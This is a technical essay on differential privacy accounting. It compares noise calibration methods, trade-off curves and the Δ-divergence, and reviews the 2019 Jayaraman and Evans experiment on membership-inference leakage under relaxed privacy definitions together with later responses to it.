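| 37 | 0.27 | 0.107 | 2.0% |

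The attack behind the third column assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's records. The attacker calculates what the counts would be without the target, subtracts them from the published counts, and adds up the 100 differences. The target's record shifts this total by 100. At σ = 37, the noise on the total has a standard deviation of 370, and an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the total exceeds 50 correctly identifies 55.4% of members and misclassifies 44.6% of non-members. At σ = 572, those rates are 50.3% and 49.7%.

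At the same certified ε, the possible leakage differs by a factor of 15. When μ is small, the advantage is close to 0.4μ, here about 4/σ, so doubling the noise roughly halves it. Every value in the table is far below the 0.46 that ε = 1 would allow on its own. Even the least noisy release protects people fairly well by the scale of Dong and colleagues, who regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, since at 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

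Groups are more exposed than individuals. A household of four can shift each count by 4, which multiplies μ by 4. The best advantage in detecting the household's presence is then 0.03 at σ = 572 and 0.41 at σ = 37.

### Blackwell dominance

Adding noise to a release processes it without going back to the data, and such processing cannot lower the release's trade-off curve. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse. If one release's curve lies on or below another's at every false positive rate, then some randomised procedure turns the more revealing release into the less revealing one. The more revealing release is then said to Blackwell-dominate the other.

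This is a strong ranking. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) explain in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that the dominating source of information is at least as useful as the other for any decision that depends on which of two hypotheses is true, whatever the stakes. Dong and colleagues show that the ranking also survives composition, so if one release dominates another, it still does after an attacker combines each of them with the same independent third release.

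Gaussian releases can always be ranked, because a larger μ lowers the whole curve. Blackwell's theorem compares two datasets at a time, and the procedure it guarantees may differ between pairs. The added-noise proof is slightly stronger than comparing curves because the same added noise works for every possible dataset, so it also covers an attacker choosing among thousands of candidate records.

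Other mechanisms cannot always be ranked. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that trade-off curves are only partially ordered, so one curve can be lower than another at some false positive rates and higher at others. When that happens, neither release is safer against every attacker.

### What changes during training

The added-noise proof assumes that the exact answers stay the same when the noise changes. This is true if a developer trains a model normally and then adds noise to the finished parameters. Farokhi and Kaafar proved in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) that, in this case, the average information a model carries about membership falls steadily as the noise grows. In their test on a linear regression trained on census data, the advantage of a loss-threshold attack also fell as the noise grew.

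DP-SGD adds noise at each training step, which changes the model used to compute the next step's gradients. A run with σ = 2 therefore produces different models and gradients from a run with σ = 1, and adding noise afterwards to the gradients from the σ = 1 run does not reproduce the σ = 2 run.

The proof still holds for the worst case that privacy accountants use. There, the target's clipped gradient has full length and points the same way whenever a batch includes it, so the model's path no longer matters. The attacker sees pure Gaussian noise at every step if the record is absent, and the same noise shifted by a fixed amount at a random selection of steps if it is present. Adding more noise to what the attacker sees, with or without the record, turns the worst case for a small σ into the worst case for a larger one. With the sampling rate and number of steps fixed, the worst-case curve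 can therefore only rise as σ increases.

*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* puts a formula on this for training in which each record enters one randomly chosen step per epoch (one pass through the data). With M steps per epoch and E epochs, no attacker who starts from a 50% suspicion can be right more often than

1/2 + (1/4)·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

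For 10 epochs of 100 steps, the limit is 60.8% at σ = 1, 54.2% at σ = 2 and 52.0% at σ = 4. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, by about a quarter when there are many steps per epoch and few epochs. The paper still shows that the worst case can occur, by constructing a model, a loss and an optimiser for which the finished model leaks exactly that much. In its experiments, the optimal attack on a linear model came close to the exact worst-case accuracy, while attacks on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, stayed near random guessing.

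For a particular dataset and model, more noise can in principle increase leakage. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and the target record's loss is zero while the parameter is within 3 of zero and rises with slope 1 beyond that. Some regression methods use a loss of this shape to ignore small errors. Training runs for two steps with a clipping threshold of 1, and each step uses every record and moves the parameter by the noisy sum of the gradients. If every other record's gradient is zero, only noise moves the parameter in step one. The target affects step two only if that noise has pushed the parameter more than 3 from zero.

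| | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target affects step two | 0.27% | 32% |
| Best advantage from seeing both noisy gradients | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| Worst-case limit on the advantage | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Tripling the noise makes this record about 40 times as exposed, although the worst-case limit falls by almost two-thirds. Something similar could happen to a real record if the model fits it quickly with little noise but never fits it with a lot, because the record's gradient would stay large for longer with more noise.

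There seems to be no published measurement of such a reversal in a real training run. In the existing measurements, more noise meant less leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that, with a loose clipping threshold, very small amounts of noise reduced its own attack to chance on models trained on CIFAR-10. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), clipping without noise cut an attack's true positive rate from 14.37% to 3.86%, and adding noise with a multiplier of 0.5 lowered it to 0.5%, with a certified ε of 62.5. Both papers tested particular attacks and averaged the results over many records, which could hide a few records whose leakage rose with noise.

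Lowering σ and changing nothing else therefore always weakens the worst-case protection. It very probably also weakens protection for the people actually in the data, but no theorem guarantees this.

### When the curves cross

Comparing noise across different kinds of mechanism is less reliable. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, compare Laplace noise of scale 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, both on a result with sensitivity 1. The exact formulas for the two trade-off curves give these figures:

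| | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.41 | 1 |
| Best possible advantage | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| Best true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Lowest error rate, starting from a 50% suspicion | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| Lowest error rate, starting from a 27% suspicion | 26.9% | 23.5% |

The Laplace release has 41% more noise, yet an attacker who starts with no idea whether the target is present does slightly better against it. An attacker who starts out fairly sure that the target is absent does much worse against it. Laplace noise of this scale satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1, so no output can multiply the odds of membership by more than 2.7. This cannot raise a 26.9% probability of membership above 50%, so the attacker might as well ignore the output and always guess "non-member". Gaussian noise, by contrast, occasionally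 produces an output that leaves little doubt about whether the target is present.

To handle such cases, Kaissis and colleagues define the Δ-divergence. It compares the lowest error rates an attacker can achieve against mechanisms A and B, given the same starting suspicion. The Δ-divergence of A to B is the largest amount, over all starting suspicions, by which the error rate against B is below the error rate against A. It measures the most protection a developer could lose by choosing B instead of A. On a graph of the trade-off curves, it is the amount by which A's curve must shift both down and left to lie entirely on or below B's.

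In this example, the regret from choosing Laplace over Gaussian is at most 0.005 (the gap between 30.9% and 30.3%), while the regret from choosing Gaussian over Laplace is up to 0.034 (26.9% versus 23.5%). Kaissis and colleagues conclude that Laplace is the lower-regret choice here, and that the usual claim that pure differential privacy is "stronger" does not hold for a narrow range of attackers.

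The divergence ranges from 0 to 0.5. A mechanism's divergence from perfect privacy is always half its best advantage, so a best advantage of 0.2 means a divergence of 0.1. Reducing the σ of the office's counts from 572 to 37 gives a divergence of 0.05.

### More noise and more leakage at the same epsilon

Crossing curves matter most when developers change the training schedule. A developer can reach the same ε and δ with little noise and small batches, or with a lot of noise and large batches. Kaissis and colleagues started from a DP-SGD run with a sampling rate of 1%, 500 steps and σ = 0.54, which satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. They compared it with runs that sampled between 4% and 90% of the records per step, for 534 to 1,500 steps, and adjusted σ to keep the guarantee at (8, 10⁻⁵). This required σ between 0.55 and 21.

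As the noise multiplier increased, vulnerability rose above that of the starting run, by up to about 0.12. This increase, which does not appear in the certificate, is more than twice what the office's counts lose between the oldest and newest accounting methods. The sampling rate had a larger effect than the number of steps.

The noisier runs leaked more because they also used each record more often, and the extra noise was just enough to keep one point of the privacy profile fixed. If the developer had raised σ without changing the schedule, the worst-case curve would have improved everywhere.

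A reconstruction experiment shows the same pattern with actual attacks. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) gave the attacker every noisy gradient, every training record except one, and a shortlist of ten candidates for the missing record, so blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum, measures how well each candidate's clipped gradient lines up with what remains, and guesses the candidate with the best total match over the whole run. When batches are small, the attacker counts only the best-matching steps, because the missing record was used in only a few.

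Hayes and colleagues also used the trade-off curve to derive an upper limit on the success of any such attack. With n equally likely candidates, the chance of picking the right one is at most the highest true positive rate achievable at a false positive rate of 1/n. They then trained models on handwritten digits for 100 steps, varied the sampling rate, and set the noise so that every run satisfied (4, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy.

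| Sampling rate | Upper limit on reconstruction | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

The attack did twice as well at the high sampling rate, although the noise was far greater. Kaissis and colleagues, who reused these settings, report a noise multiplier of about 0.6 at the low rate. At the high rate, the multiplier must be close to 10.8, the value the exact Gaussian formula gives for full batches.

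This happens because the two runs spread their leakage differently. At a sampling rate of 1%, a record has a 37% chance of never entering a batch in 100 steps, in which case the model reveals nothing about it. If the record is sampled, there is little noise to hide it. At 99%, the record is in almost every batch, and every run leaks a moderate amount. A certificate with a δ of 10⁻⁵ depends on rare, highly revealing outputs, where the two runs match, but they differ on the ordinary outputs that most attackers care about.

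Kaissis and colleagues applied the Δ-divergence to these runs and found that the limit on reconstruction rose almost linearly with it. An excess vulnerability of 0.12 corresponded to about 15 percentage points more reconstruction. They note that developers are currently advised to use large sampling rates and many steps to get accurate models, which leads them towards the more vulnerable settings.

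More noise at a fixed ε does not always improve accuracy either. Kaissis and colleagues revisited seven CIFAR-10 training runs that Soham De and colleagues had designed in 2022. All seven satisfied (8, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy with the same sampling rate, but they differed in σ and in the number of steps. Accuracy peaked at σ = 3, while excess vulnerability kept rising with σ, so the runs with σ above 3 were less accurate and easier to attack than the run at 3.

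In some systems, people have no control over this kind of exposure. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) studied training methods that let each person choose their own ε and meet it by adjusting how often that person's record is sampled. If many people choose a strict budget, their records enter fewer batches, and the system has to sample everyone else more often to keep the batches the same size. Each person's ε and δ stay as agreed while the rest of their privacy profile shifts. Kaiser and colleagues showed that a group of participants could choose budgets that deliberately expose someone else, and report successful attacks on 62% of the people they targeted. They propose adding a cap on the Δ-divergence to the guarantee, alongside ε and δ.

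### Why Rényi values cannot settle the ranking

If one mechanism Blackwell-dominates another, its Rényi divergence is at least as high at every order. But a mechanism can have divergence at least as high at every order above 1 without dominating the other, so comparing the divergences that RDP accountants compute is not enough to establish dominance.

Dong and colleagues prove this by comparing randomised response with Gaussian noise. In a coin-flip survey with ε = 1, people give their true answer 73% of the time. The survey's Rényi divergence at order 2 is 0.74, compared with 1 for a Gaussian release with μ = 1, and it is lower at every other order too. The survey is therefore safer by this measure, but the best advantage against it is 0.46, compared with 0.38 against the Gaussian release. This means an attacker who starts from a 50% suspicion can guess correctly more often from the survey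 answer.

Gaussian noise has some very large privacy losses, which raise its divergence at every order, while the survey's loss is always exactly 1 or −1. The attacker with a 50% suspicion gains little from rare, extreme outputs. This attacker's success depends on how often an output favors the correct guess, which is 73% of the time for the survey answer and 69% for the Gaussian release.

The Rényi ranking becomes more reliable when mechanisms run many times. Mu and colleagues proved that if one source of information has higher Rényi divergences than another at every positive order and in both directions, then enough independent repetitions of it will Blackwell-dominate the same number of repetitions of the other. The theorem needs some technical conditions, which the survey and the Gaussian release meet. The number of repetitions needed can be hard to determine. In one of their examples,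 two repetitions of one source dominate two of the other, but three do not dominate three.

Long training runs are also easier to rank, because the total privacy loss becomes approximately Gaussian over many steps and Gaussian releases can always be ranked. Kaissis and colleagues bound how far two long runs can be from a clear ranking, and the bound shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps. They tried it on two runs with a sampling rate of 0.09%, modelled on the fine-tuning of a very large image classifier. One had σ = 2 and 1.4 million steps, and the other had σ = 3 and 3.4 million. The excess vulnerability from choosing the noisier run was at most 0.0008, compared with the 0.12 they found between small batches and nearly full ones over a few hundred to 1,500 steps.

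## The 2019 experiment that fixed epsilon and compared definitions

In early work on private deep learning, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov needed a privacy budget (ε) of 369,200 to train a network on handwritten digits in 2015. A year later, Abadi and colleagues used the moments accountant to report an ε of 2 for the same digits. Nobody had checked whether the risk to the people in the data had fallen by a similar factor.

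*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) found that, at the same certified ε, relaxed definitions gave better accuracy and more leakage. Most later arguments about whether relaxed definitions weaken privacy go back to this result.

### Four ways to choose the noise

The experiment used two tasks with 100 classes each. In CIFAR-100 the model has to name the object in a small photograph, which Jayaraman and Evans first compressed to 50 numbers. In Purchase-100 it has to sort customers into shopping styles from their record of 100 frequently bought items. For each task they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, always on 10,000 records. Without any noise, the models reached these accuracies:

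| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, logistic regression | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, neural network | 100% | 16.8% |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 94.2% | 69.5% |
| Purchase-100, neural network | 98.2% | 60.5% |

They then trained private versions with noisy, clipped gradients, at eleven values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and a δ of 0.00001. At each ε they calibrated the noise in four ways: with naive composition, advanced composition, zCDP, and the RDP accountant in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library. They left out CDP because it composes the same way as zCDP. They kept the batch size (200), clipping threshold (1) and learning rate the same throughout, and repeated each run five times.

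At a given ε, the "naive" and "RDP" models came from the same training algorithm, and the choice of definition could affect them only by changing the amount of noise added.

Jayaraman and Evans measured utility as accuracy loss, the share of the non-private model's test accuracy that the private model gives up. A loss of 0 means the two models are equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, a loss of about 0.94 means the private model does no better than random guessing, which is right 1% of the time with 100 classes.

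To measure leakage, they ran three attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The first was the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues. In the second, from Shokri and colleagues, the attacker trains five "shadow" models on similar data. The attacker knows which records trained each shadow model, so they can train another network to recognise the confidence scores typical of members, and then apply it to the target model. The third attack tries to recover a missing attribute of a record by testing every possible value and keeping the one that brings the model's loss on the record closest to its average training loss.

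### More accuracy and more leakage at the same epsilon

Logistic regression on CIFAR-100 shows the pattern most clearly. Each cell gives the accuracy loss, then the number of members (out of 10,000) that the loss attack exposed when the attacker tolerated a 5% false positive rate.

| ε | Naive | Advanced | zCDP | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 / 0 | 0.93 / 0 | 0.88 / 0 | 0.51 / 122 |
| 10 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.87 / 0 | 0.47 / 137 | 0.09 / 329 |
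| 100 | 0.48 / 152 | 0.53 / 138 | 0.08 / 362 | 0.00 / 456 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 / 413 | 0.20 / 301 | 0.00 / 514 | 0.00 / 530 |

At ε = 10, a model using naive composition barely beats guessing, while one using RDP keeps 91% of the achievable accuracy. The number of exposed members is 0 with naive composition, 329 with RDP, and 704 for the non-private model.

These counts are hard to interpret as numbers of people at risk. Jayaraman and Evans describe them as members whose score passes the attacker's threshold, but an attacker guessing at random with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 500 of the 10,000 members. Most counts in the table are lower than that, and those for the useless models are exactly 0. The counts seem to involve a stricter test than the one described, so I would use them only to compare models.

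The differences in attack advantage between definitions are larger for the neural network, at least at very high budgets. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1,000, the shadow-model attack had an advantage of 0.034 against the naive model, 0.219 against zCDP and 0.277 against RDP. The loss attack reached 0.399 against RDP. The attribute attack's advantage followed the same order in both kinds of model, with the relaxed definitions leaking more.

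In their conference talk, Jayaraman and Evans also pointed out a pair of models with very different budgets and nearly identical behaviour. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, RDP at ε = 10 and naive composition at ε = 500 both lost about 10% of the accuracy and both had an advantage of 0.06 against the loss attack. The counts of exposed members agree as well:

| | RDP, ε = 10 | Naive, ε = 500 |
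|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Exposed at a 1% false positive rate | 55 | 53 |
| Exposed at 2% | 109 | 112 |
| Exposed at 5% | 329 | 328 |

The attacker probably does equally well at ε = 500 under naive composition and at ε = 10 under RDP because the two training runs are practically the same. Jayaraman and Evans's remarks about when advanced composition falls behind suggest that training lasted 100 epochs. If so, the classical Gaussian formula with naive composition gives a noise multiplier of about 1.14 at ε = 500, and an RDP calculation gives about 1.06 at ε = 10.

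For the neural network, the same two budgets also give similar accuracy loss (0.53 and 0.54) and the same advantage (0.07). The counts of exposed members agree less well there, with 108 under RDP and 58 under naive composition at the 5% rate, so some of the smaller gaps in these tables are probably due to chance.

### Where RDP's advantage comes from

For the CIFAR-100 logistic regression, RDP at ε = 1 gives up about as much accuracy as zCDP at ε = 10.

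Sampling almost certainly explains the difference, because RDP can take it into account and zCDP can't. A batch of 200 from 10,000 records is a sampling rate of 2%, which the composition formulas that Jayaraman and Evans list for the other methods leave out. If those methods count one release per epoch, then 100 epochs are equivalent to the office's 100 counts, and certifying ε = 1 takes a σ of 572 under naive composition and 49 under zCDP. With 5,000 steps at a 2% sampling rate, RDP needs a σ of about 7.

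The drop from 49 to 7 comes from counting the randomness of the batches, so the experiment compares four sets of assumptions rather than four definitions. Naive composition that also accounted for sampling would give a different figure. I don't think this undermines the main result, since the leakage depends on the noise that each set of assumptions produced, but it makes the columns a poor guide to how each definition alone affects noise and utility.

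### When the relaxed method needs more noise

In most of the experiment, the more relaxed method also adds less noise, so higher leakage under RDP than under naive composition could be due to either the relaxation or the lower noise. Separating the two effects requires a case where the more relaxed method adds more noise, as advanced composition does at large privacy budgets.

Advanced composition is one of the three relaxations that Jayaraman and Evans tested. Its total privacy loss includes the term kε(e^ε − 1), which is negligible when each release has a small ε but grows exponentially as ε increases. With 100 releases and a total budget of 1,000, naive composition allows each release an ε of 10. The standard advanced formula allows only about 1.8, because e^ε is about 22,000 when ε is 10. For 100 releases, the two methods allow the same ε per release at a total budget of about 42, and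 above that advanced composition requires more noise.

If the relaxation itself caused leakage, advanced composition should go on leaking more than naive composition at ε = 500 and 1,000. If the noise is what matters, the order should flip. It flips:

| Model | ε | Accuracy loss, naive | Accuracy loss, advanced | Exposed, naive | Exposed, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, logistic regression | 500 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 328 | 256 |
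| | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 413 | 301 |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 500 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 227 | 84 |
| | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 427 | 145 |
| CIFAR-100, neural network | 500 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 58 | 31 |
| | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 131 | 74 |

(Members exposed by the loss attack at a 5% false positive rate.)

Jayaraman and Evans also report these counts at false positive rates of 1% and 2%. Across all three rates, advanced composition exposes fewer members than naive composition in 17 of the 18 comparisons. In the other, it exposes 4 members and naive composition exposes 3. The shadow-model attack is also less effective under advanced composition. Its advantage against the CIFAR-100 network at ε = 1,000 is 0.002, compared with 0.034 under naive composition.

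The results are less clear near the break-even point. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100 at ε = 50, the two methods should need almost the same noise, and they lose almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But naive composition exposes 16 members and advanced composition exposes 73. At ε = 100, advanced composition exposes more members at the two stricter false positive rates and fewer at the looser one. A gap of a few dozen members is therefore weak evidence by itself. The reversal at the high budgets is larger than that in most rows, and it appears in every model in the table.

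This is the paper's most informative comparison for separating the effect of the definition from the effect of the noise, but Jayaraman and Evans hardly use it. They mention the extra noise of advanced composition to explain its poor accuracy, and they observe that for every model the leakage is in line with the amount of noise.

An earlier draft supplies a second case, apparently by accident. There, Jayaraman and Evans reported shadow-model results for the CIFAR-100 network at ε = 1,000 in which advanced composition leaked far more than naive composition:

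| | Draft: accuracy loss | Draft: leakage | Published: accuracy loss | Published: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.59 | 0.063 | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Advanced | 0.06 | 0.533 | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| zCDP | 0.00 | 0.468 | 0.22 | 0.219 |
| RDP | 0.07 | 0.550 | 0.24 | 0.277 |

The draft and the published paper clip gradients differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both use the same definition of advanced composition, but its position relative to the other definitions changed. In the draft, it was nearly as accurate as the non-private model, so it evidently had little noise, and it leaked about as much as RDP. In the published paper, it had the most noise and leaked the least.

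The draft also contains a smaller reversal between zCDP and RDP. RDP is the weaker requirement, but zCDP exposed more members at budgets above 10. Jayaraman and Evans explained that their RDP formula added more noise than zCDP once ε passed ln(1/δ), which is 11.5 here.

### From "relaxations go bad" to a gap between bounds and attacks

The explanation of the result changed considerably in six months. Jayaraman and Evans first posted the work on 24 February 2019. The next day, Jayaraman presented it at a seminar in Maryland as *When Relaxations Go Bad* (Jayaraman, 2019), which was also the paper's first title. The full title put "Differentially-Private" in quotation marks, apparently to question whether models trained under relaxed definitions fully deserved the name.

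According to the draft, zCDP and RDP were more vulnerable to the attribute attack "due to their relaxation of differential privacy guarantee", and they added less noise because they "consider only expected privacy loss". The second claim is wrong because both definitions also limit large losses.

By June the paper had its present title. In the abstract they posted that month, Jayaraman and Evans gave their main finding as "there is no way to obtain privacy for free". They added that relaxed definitions that reduce the noise "also increase the measured privacy leakage". The conference proceedings printed the same abstract in August. In the acknowledgements, they thank Úlfar Erlingsson of Google for pointing out "key misunderstandings" in an early version and for persuading them to clip each record's gradient separately.

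The second correction, from batch clipping to per-record clipping, reduced the noise needed. Clipping a batch's average gradient requires enough noise to hide the whole batch's gradient, rather than one record's share of it. When Jayaraman and Evans compared the two for logistic regression on CIFAR-100, models with batch clipping learned nothing useful, while per-record clipping brought the RDP model close to the non-private accuracy at ε = 100. Per-record clipping also widened the differences between the four methods.

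On 12 August, two days before the conference opened, they posted a last revision, which mostly replaces "relaxed definitions" with "variants". It also includes a passage that is not in the proceedings. According to this passage, the variants are techniques for analysing composition and "by themselves they do not impact the noise added", and the actual privacy depends only on that noise. The paper's statements that RDP leaks, according to the revision, mean that a mechanism calibrated with RDP leaks.

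The revised abstract also changes the main finding, which is now the "huge gap" between what any of the methods can guarantee and what current attacks can measure. The discussion keeps the claim about relaxation but limits it to comparisons at the same privacy budget, where tighter bounds and lower noise bring more concrete risk.

I think the claim is right with that condition, and it matters in practice because developers usually keep their target ε when they adopt a better accountant. Readers who know only the June abstract could still conclude that relaxed definitions should be avoided, as Erlingsson and colleagues feared. Jayaraman and Evans still show that older abstract on the university page for the paper.

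### How far the numbers can be trusted

All the leakage figures are lower bounds from fairly simple attacks. Neither membership attack uses the noisy gradients or adjusts its threshold for each record. Jayaraman and Evans acknowledge this and expect future attacks to infer more.

Because the attacks are weak, a result of zero is only limited evidence of privacy. On the CIFAR-100 network, 29 of the 44 combinations of budget and method expose nobody at any of the three false positive rates. At ε = 1, all four methods score zero and all four models are close to random guessing, so the experiment can't show how the definitions compare at that budget. The naive method gives much the same result at ε = 10 in all three models for which the paper gives counts. It leaks nothing measurable because it has learned almost nothing, so a developer couldn't use it in place of the RDP model.

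The most quoted differences come from the high end of the range. The gap between advantages of 0.034 and 0.277 on the neural network is at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee is meaningless in practice under any definition. At ε = 10, the RDP version of that network had an advantage of 0.07 and had lost 53% of its accuracy, leaving it correct about 8% of the time.

Logistic regression works tolerably well with noise, but on CIFAR-100 the loss attack has an advantage of only 0.12 even against the model with no noise. In the talk, Jayaraman and Evans described this leakage as "not considerable". Differences between definitions for that model are therefore confined to the range from 0 to 0.12. With five runs and standard errors of 0.003 or 0.004, the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the shadow-model attack at ε = 1,000 separates naive composition from RDP by only 0.065 to 0.080.

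The neural networks leak more because they overfit badly. The CIFAR-100 network classified every training image correctly but got 83% of the test images wrong, and the attacks exploit that gap. Without noise, the loss attack reached an advantage of 0.72 against this network. A developer with more data, or with a model already trained on public images, would start with a much smaller gap. But pre-training has its own difficulties. In a trial for the draft, Jayaraman and Evans first trained a Purchase-100 model on separate data, and its accuracy went from 73.8% before private training to 73.6% after.

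The training settings may also exaggerate how much noise reduces utility. Jayaraman and Evans chose the regularisation strength once, on the non-private model, and held the learning rate, batch size and clipping threshold fixed while the noise varied by orders of magnitude. Settings chosen for training without noise rarely work well when there is a lot of it. Tuning each model separately would probably have improved the noisier ones, but the comparison would have been less controlled because the models at a given ε would have differed in more than their noise.

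One result does suggest that the leakage is more than luck. Jayaraman and Evans retrained the CIFAR-100 network with RDP at ε = 1,000 and attacked each copy. In one run the attacker flagged 6,150 members and 2,126 non-members, so 74% of the accusations were right. A second run gave almost the same totals. Of the records flagged in both, 4,370 were members and 1,080 were not, which raises the share to 80%, and for records flagged in all five runs it was 82%. The attack keeps finding many of the same people, so averages over all 10,000 members understate the exposure of some of them. (An organisation that really published five such models would also spend five budgets.)

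The attribute attack's score compares the attacker's success on members with success on non-members. At meaningful privacy budgets, it stayed below 0.02 for logistic regression on CIFAR-100 under all four accounting methods. But an attacker can also guess a missing attribute from patterns the model has learned about the whole population. These guesses work equally well on people outside the training data, so the score does not capture them, and none of the four methods would prevent them. Jayaraman's later summary of dissertation research, *Inference Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, concludes that differential privacy can stop membership inference but not this kind of attribute inference, because it was never meant to hide facts about the distribution.

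### A stronger attack and a newer accountant

The 2019 experiment gave the attacker equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice members are usually rarer. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, the candidates might be everyone in the city. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the attacker's precision, the share of candidates labeled as members who really are members, at different ratios of non-members to members.

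Precision depends heavily on the ratio of non-members to members. The attack that reached 74% precision on the CIFAR-100 network flagged 61.5% of members and 21.3% of non-members. With ten non-members for every member, the same rates give a precision of only 22%. The advantage is 0.40 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether most of the records an attacker flags are members.

Precision falls less for an attacker who accuses fewer records and is more confident about each, so Jayaraman and colleagues designed two attacks that work this way. The first, Merlin, perturbs a record slightly many times and counts how often the model's loss goes up. Training pushes the loss down at the training records, so a record is probably a member if almost every small change raises its loss. The second, Morgan, combines this count with limits on the loss itself. Against non-private models, Morgan reached high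 precision even when members were scarce. Private models were vulnerable too, but only at privacy budgets well above those for which the theory offers meaningful protection. The stronger attacks narrowed but did not close the gap between the theoretical bound and measured leakage that the 2019 revision had emphasised.

For the private models in this second study, Jayaraman and colleagues dropped the four methods of 2019 and calibrated with Gaussian differential privacy. They used a formula that treats the whole training run as a single Gaussian release with

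μ = q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where q is the sampling rate and T the number of steps, and then converted μ to an ε and a δ.

For a run like those of 2019, with a 2% sampling rate and 5,000 steps, this formula certifies ε = 1 with a σ of about 5.3, while the RDP calculation with the standard conversion requires about 7. The formula is an approximation for long runs, so part of the difference may come from approximation error rather than a tighter bound. If the 2019 comparison were repeated with Gaussian differential privacy as a fifth definition, its model would be trained with less noise than the RDP model at the same ε, and should be a little more accurate and a little easier to attack. RDP, which leaked the most of the four definitions in 2019, would then look like the cautious choice even though its noise had not changed.

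## The same data compared at equal noise

At the conference where Jayaraman and Evans presented their experiment, Erlingsson and three colleagues from Google drew a different lesson from the same numbers in a poster. One of the four was Ilya Mironov, who had introduced Rényi differential privacy (RDP) two years earlier. In the full version of the poster's text, they object to the word "relaxed" because security researchers usually relax a requirement by assuming a weaker attacker. zCDP and RDP assume an equally powerful attacker and only calculate the worst case more precisely.

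### Rows of equal loss

Jayaraman and Evans arranged their results by certified ε. Erlingsson and colleagues regrouped the CIFAR-100 logistic regression results so that each row holds models with roughly the same loss. Each cell gives the certified ε, then the number of members (out of 10,000) exposed at a 5% false positive rate.

| Loss | Naive | Advanced | zCDP | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.93 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.05 / 0 |
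| about 0.65 | 50 / 16 | 50 / 73 | 5 / 45 | 0.5 / 27 |
| about 0.50 | 100 / 152 | 100 / 138 | 10 / 157 | 1 / 122 |

In the bottom row, the attack does about equally well against all four models, while the certified ε falls from 100 to 1. On this reading, RDP gives a much lower upper bound for a model that leaks about as much as the others, and does not itself cause the leakage.

The table has two small errors. The note gives 157 where the conference proceedings print 137, though the row is just as even with 137. The note also describes the loss as training loss, a proxy for the amount of noise, but the numbers are the accuracy loss that Jayaraman and Evans measured on test records, so strictly speaking the rows match models by utility rather than by noise.

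We can estimate whether they also match by noise. Erlingsson and colleagues list the noise multipliers for RDP. For the other methods, we can calculate the multipliers from the composition formulas if we assume that each epoch counts as one release and that training lasted 100 epochs, as in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020), which reused the setup. The estimates are below, with each model's accuracy loss in brackets.

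| Row | Naive | Advanced | zCDP | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 572 (0.93) | 300 (0.93) | 481 (0.94) | 137 (0.94) |
| 0.65 | 11.4 (0.65) | 12.6 (0.64) | 10.5 (0.62) | 13.8 (0.68) |
| 0.50 | 5.7 (0.48) | 8.6 (0.53) | 5.7 (0.47) | 7.0 (0.51) |

In the bottom row, accuracy loss rises with noise, as a proxy should, though the noisiest model has only about 50% more noise than the least noisy. In the top row, the proxy fails because the models already guess at random and can't get worse. Noise levels that differ by a factor of four all produce the same loss.

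The middle row fits the argument least well. Naive composition exposes 16 members and advanced composition 73, at almost the same accuracy loss. In order of increasing noise, the counts are 45, 16, 73 and 27, whereas they should fall as the noise rises if small differences in noise explained them. The 73 looks like an outlier. At a 1% false positive rate, the same advanced-composition models expose 19 members, while the less noisy ones at ε = 100 expose 18.

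### Members flagged five times out of five

The counting method probably explains much of this scatter. According to Erlingsson and colleagues, a member was counted only if the attack flagged it in all five training runs. One run that differed from the other four can therefore remove most of the records from the count, which makes small counts erratic.

The rule also explains the zeros. At a 5% false positive rate, the chance that random guessing flags a particular member five times in a row is 0.05⁵, or 0.003 members in 10,000.

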